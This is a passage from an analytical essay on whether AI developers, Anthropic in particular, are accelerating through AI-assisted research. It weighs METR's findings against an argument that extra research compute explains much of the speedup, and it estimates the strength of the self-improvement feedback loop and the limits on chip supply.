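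On 29 November The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His claim and the October finding could both be true, though they seem to conflict unless a lot changed within weeks. If AI research is getting harder, as chip design did at Intel, DeepMind's models could be doing a large part of the research while the company's progress continues on the same trend.

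### Is computing power the next bottleneck?

If AI does more of the thinking and programming, experiments become the slow part of research, and they depend on computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR credited AI with progress that came from more computing power. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train finished models, but not in the computing power used for research experiments.

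The argument uses Greenblatt's rule, under which progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46 if AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company's computing power for research stays the same. But the researchers would have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has reason to double that computing power too, which would bring the pace to twice the original. AI then accounts for 55% of the speedup and the extra chips for 45%. If METR is right that AI-assisted research explains 80% of the acceleration, AI's share of the total falls to 44% and the chips' share to 36%.

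What staff told METR supports this. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as saying they could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another as saying their work was no longer limited by code, only by ideas and computing power.

Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs Anthropic the same as the last. The cost probably rises, because Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers. If it rises steeply, Anthropic would have added fewer chips, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, that share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5 times with every doubling in the number of chips.

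Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips around. But for METR's figure to be right, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic's finance chief spends 30 to 40% of the working week on computing power, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview.

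METR saw no bottleneck, including in computing power for experiments, that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Tadepalli doesn't dispute this, but attributes it to Anthropic's ability to buy more computing power. The two differ mainly on what would happen if Anthropic couldn't. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress, and 12 times as productive to quadruple it. Outsiders can't tell how close the company is to needing such gains, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

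The supply of chips will eventually limit a developer's growth, though not for some years. Epoch AI points out that the top developers still control less than half of the world's computing power for AI. This has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand faster than the world's supply. Suppose a company has 10% of the supply and triples its chips every year while the supply doubles. After five years it has 76%, and in the sixth it would need more chips than exist. From then on it could grow only as fast as the world adds chip factories and power stations. Building those faster would be hard, because the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI capacity.

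### What Anthropic improved and what it bought

AI developers no longer face the shortage of researchers that held back the chip industry. A company whose model can do research can add research labour within months by buying chips, and every copy of the model starts out fully trained.

But a developer that buys chips with its investors' money is expanding, much like a café chain that opens more cafés. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration. Computing power still grew at the old rate, though, and progress depended on that growth both before and after the acceleration. Even improvements in software are hard to separate from purchases. Epoch AI suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, or from a few methods that help only with enough computing power.

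AI developers now get some of their money from their models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Better models bring in more customers, whose payments fund more chips, which help to make better models. This feedback loop is real, but it depends on customers' budgets as well as the company's own methods. Tenfold annual growth can't last long in any market, because it would take a company from $10 billion in revenue to $10 trillion in three years, about a third of the annual output of the United States.

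METR's guess gives a rough idea of the multiplication factor, k. If a year of progress at the old pace is one unit, Anthropic gains two units a year at the new pace. If AI caused 80% of the second unit, then earlier improvements in AI account for 0.8 of the two units, and people, purchases and outside ideas for the other 1.2. If the pace stayed at two units a year, k would be 0.8 ÷ 2, or 0.4. Tadepalli's division of the credit would make it 0.22, but if better models earned the money for the extra chips, those chips are part of the loop and 0.4 is the fairer figure.

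Both figures are well below 1, though probably higher than anything Engelbart's laboratory achieved. They don't show that the process will level off, because the pace may still be rising. Suppose two developers each double their pace this year, then the first stays at that pace while the second doubles its pace again every year. Both make 2 units of progress in the first year, but after four years the first has made 8 and the second 30. Anthropic has been moving at its faster pace for only about a year, so its record is still too short to show which pattern it is following.

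### The margin so far

How far Anthropic has moved beyond its starting capacity depends, again, on the measure. One measure is the length of the software tasks its models can complete. In March 2024 its best model could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its successor could complete tasks that take 12 hours, 180 times as long. But much of that increase came from bigger computers, and it reflects the model's abilities, not how much the company gets done.

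Output per researcher has perhaps risen two- to threefold since 2024. That is a much smaller gain than the ninefold fall in labour hours at Boeing's bomber plant, and both figures exclude the cost of equipment. The speed of further improvement, which matters most for an explosion, has roughly doubled, though it could have risen by as little as 30% or as much as threefold. Neither Toyota nor Engelbart's laboratory showed a comparable rise in that speed, but the increase is still far short of the "extremely large margin" in Mennen's question.

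If an AI developer did improve itself far beyond its starting capacity, Mennen's original claim would still hold, because he only doubted that an organisation could do it without an AI. Benthall would also have been right, since he counted an organisation's software as part of the organisation. But the developer's success would refute the broader claim that no existing organisation can improve itself without limit, or at least show that the limit is much further out. METR could get an early indication of this by repeating its pilot with each new model on harder and less clearly specified tasks. If the gain from one model to the next kept growing while the models came out at least as often, the loop would be getting stronger.
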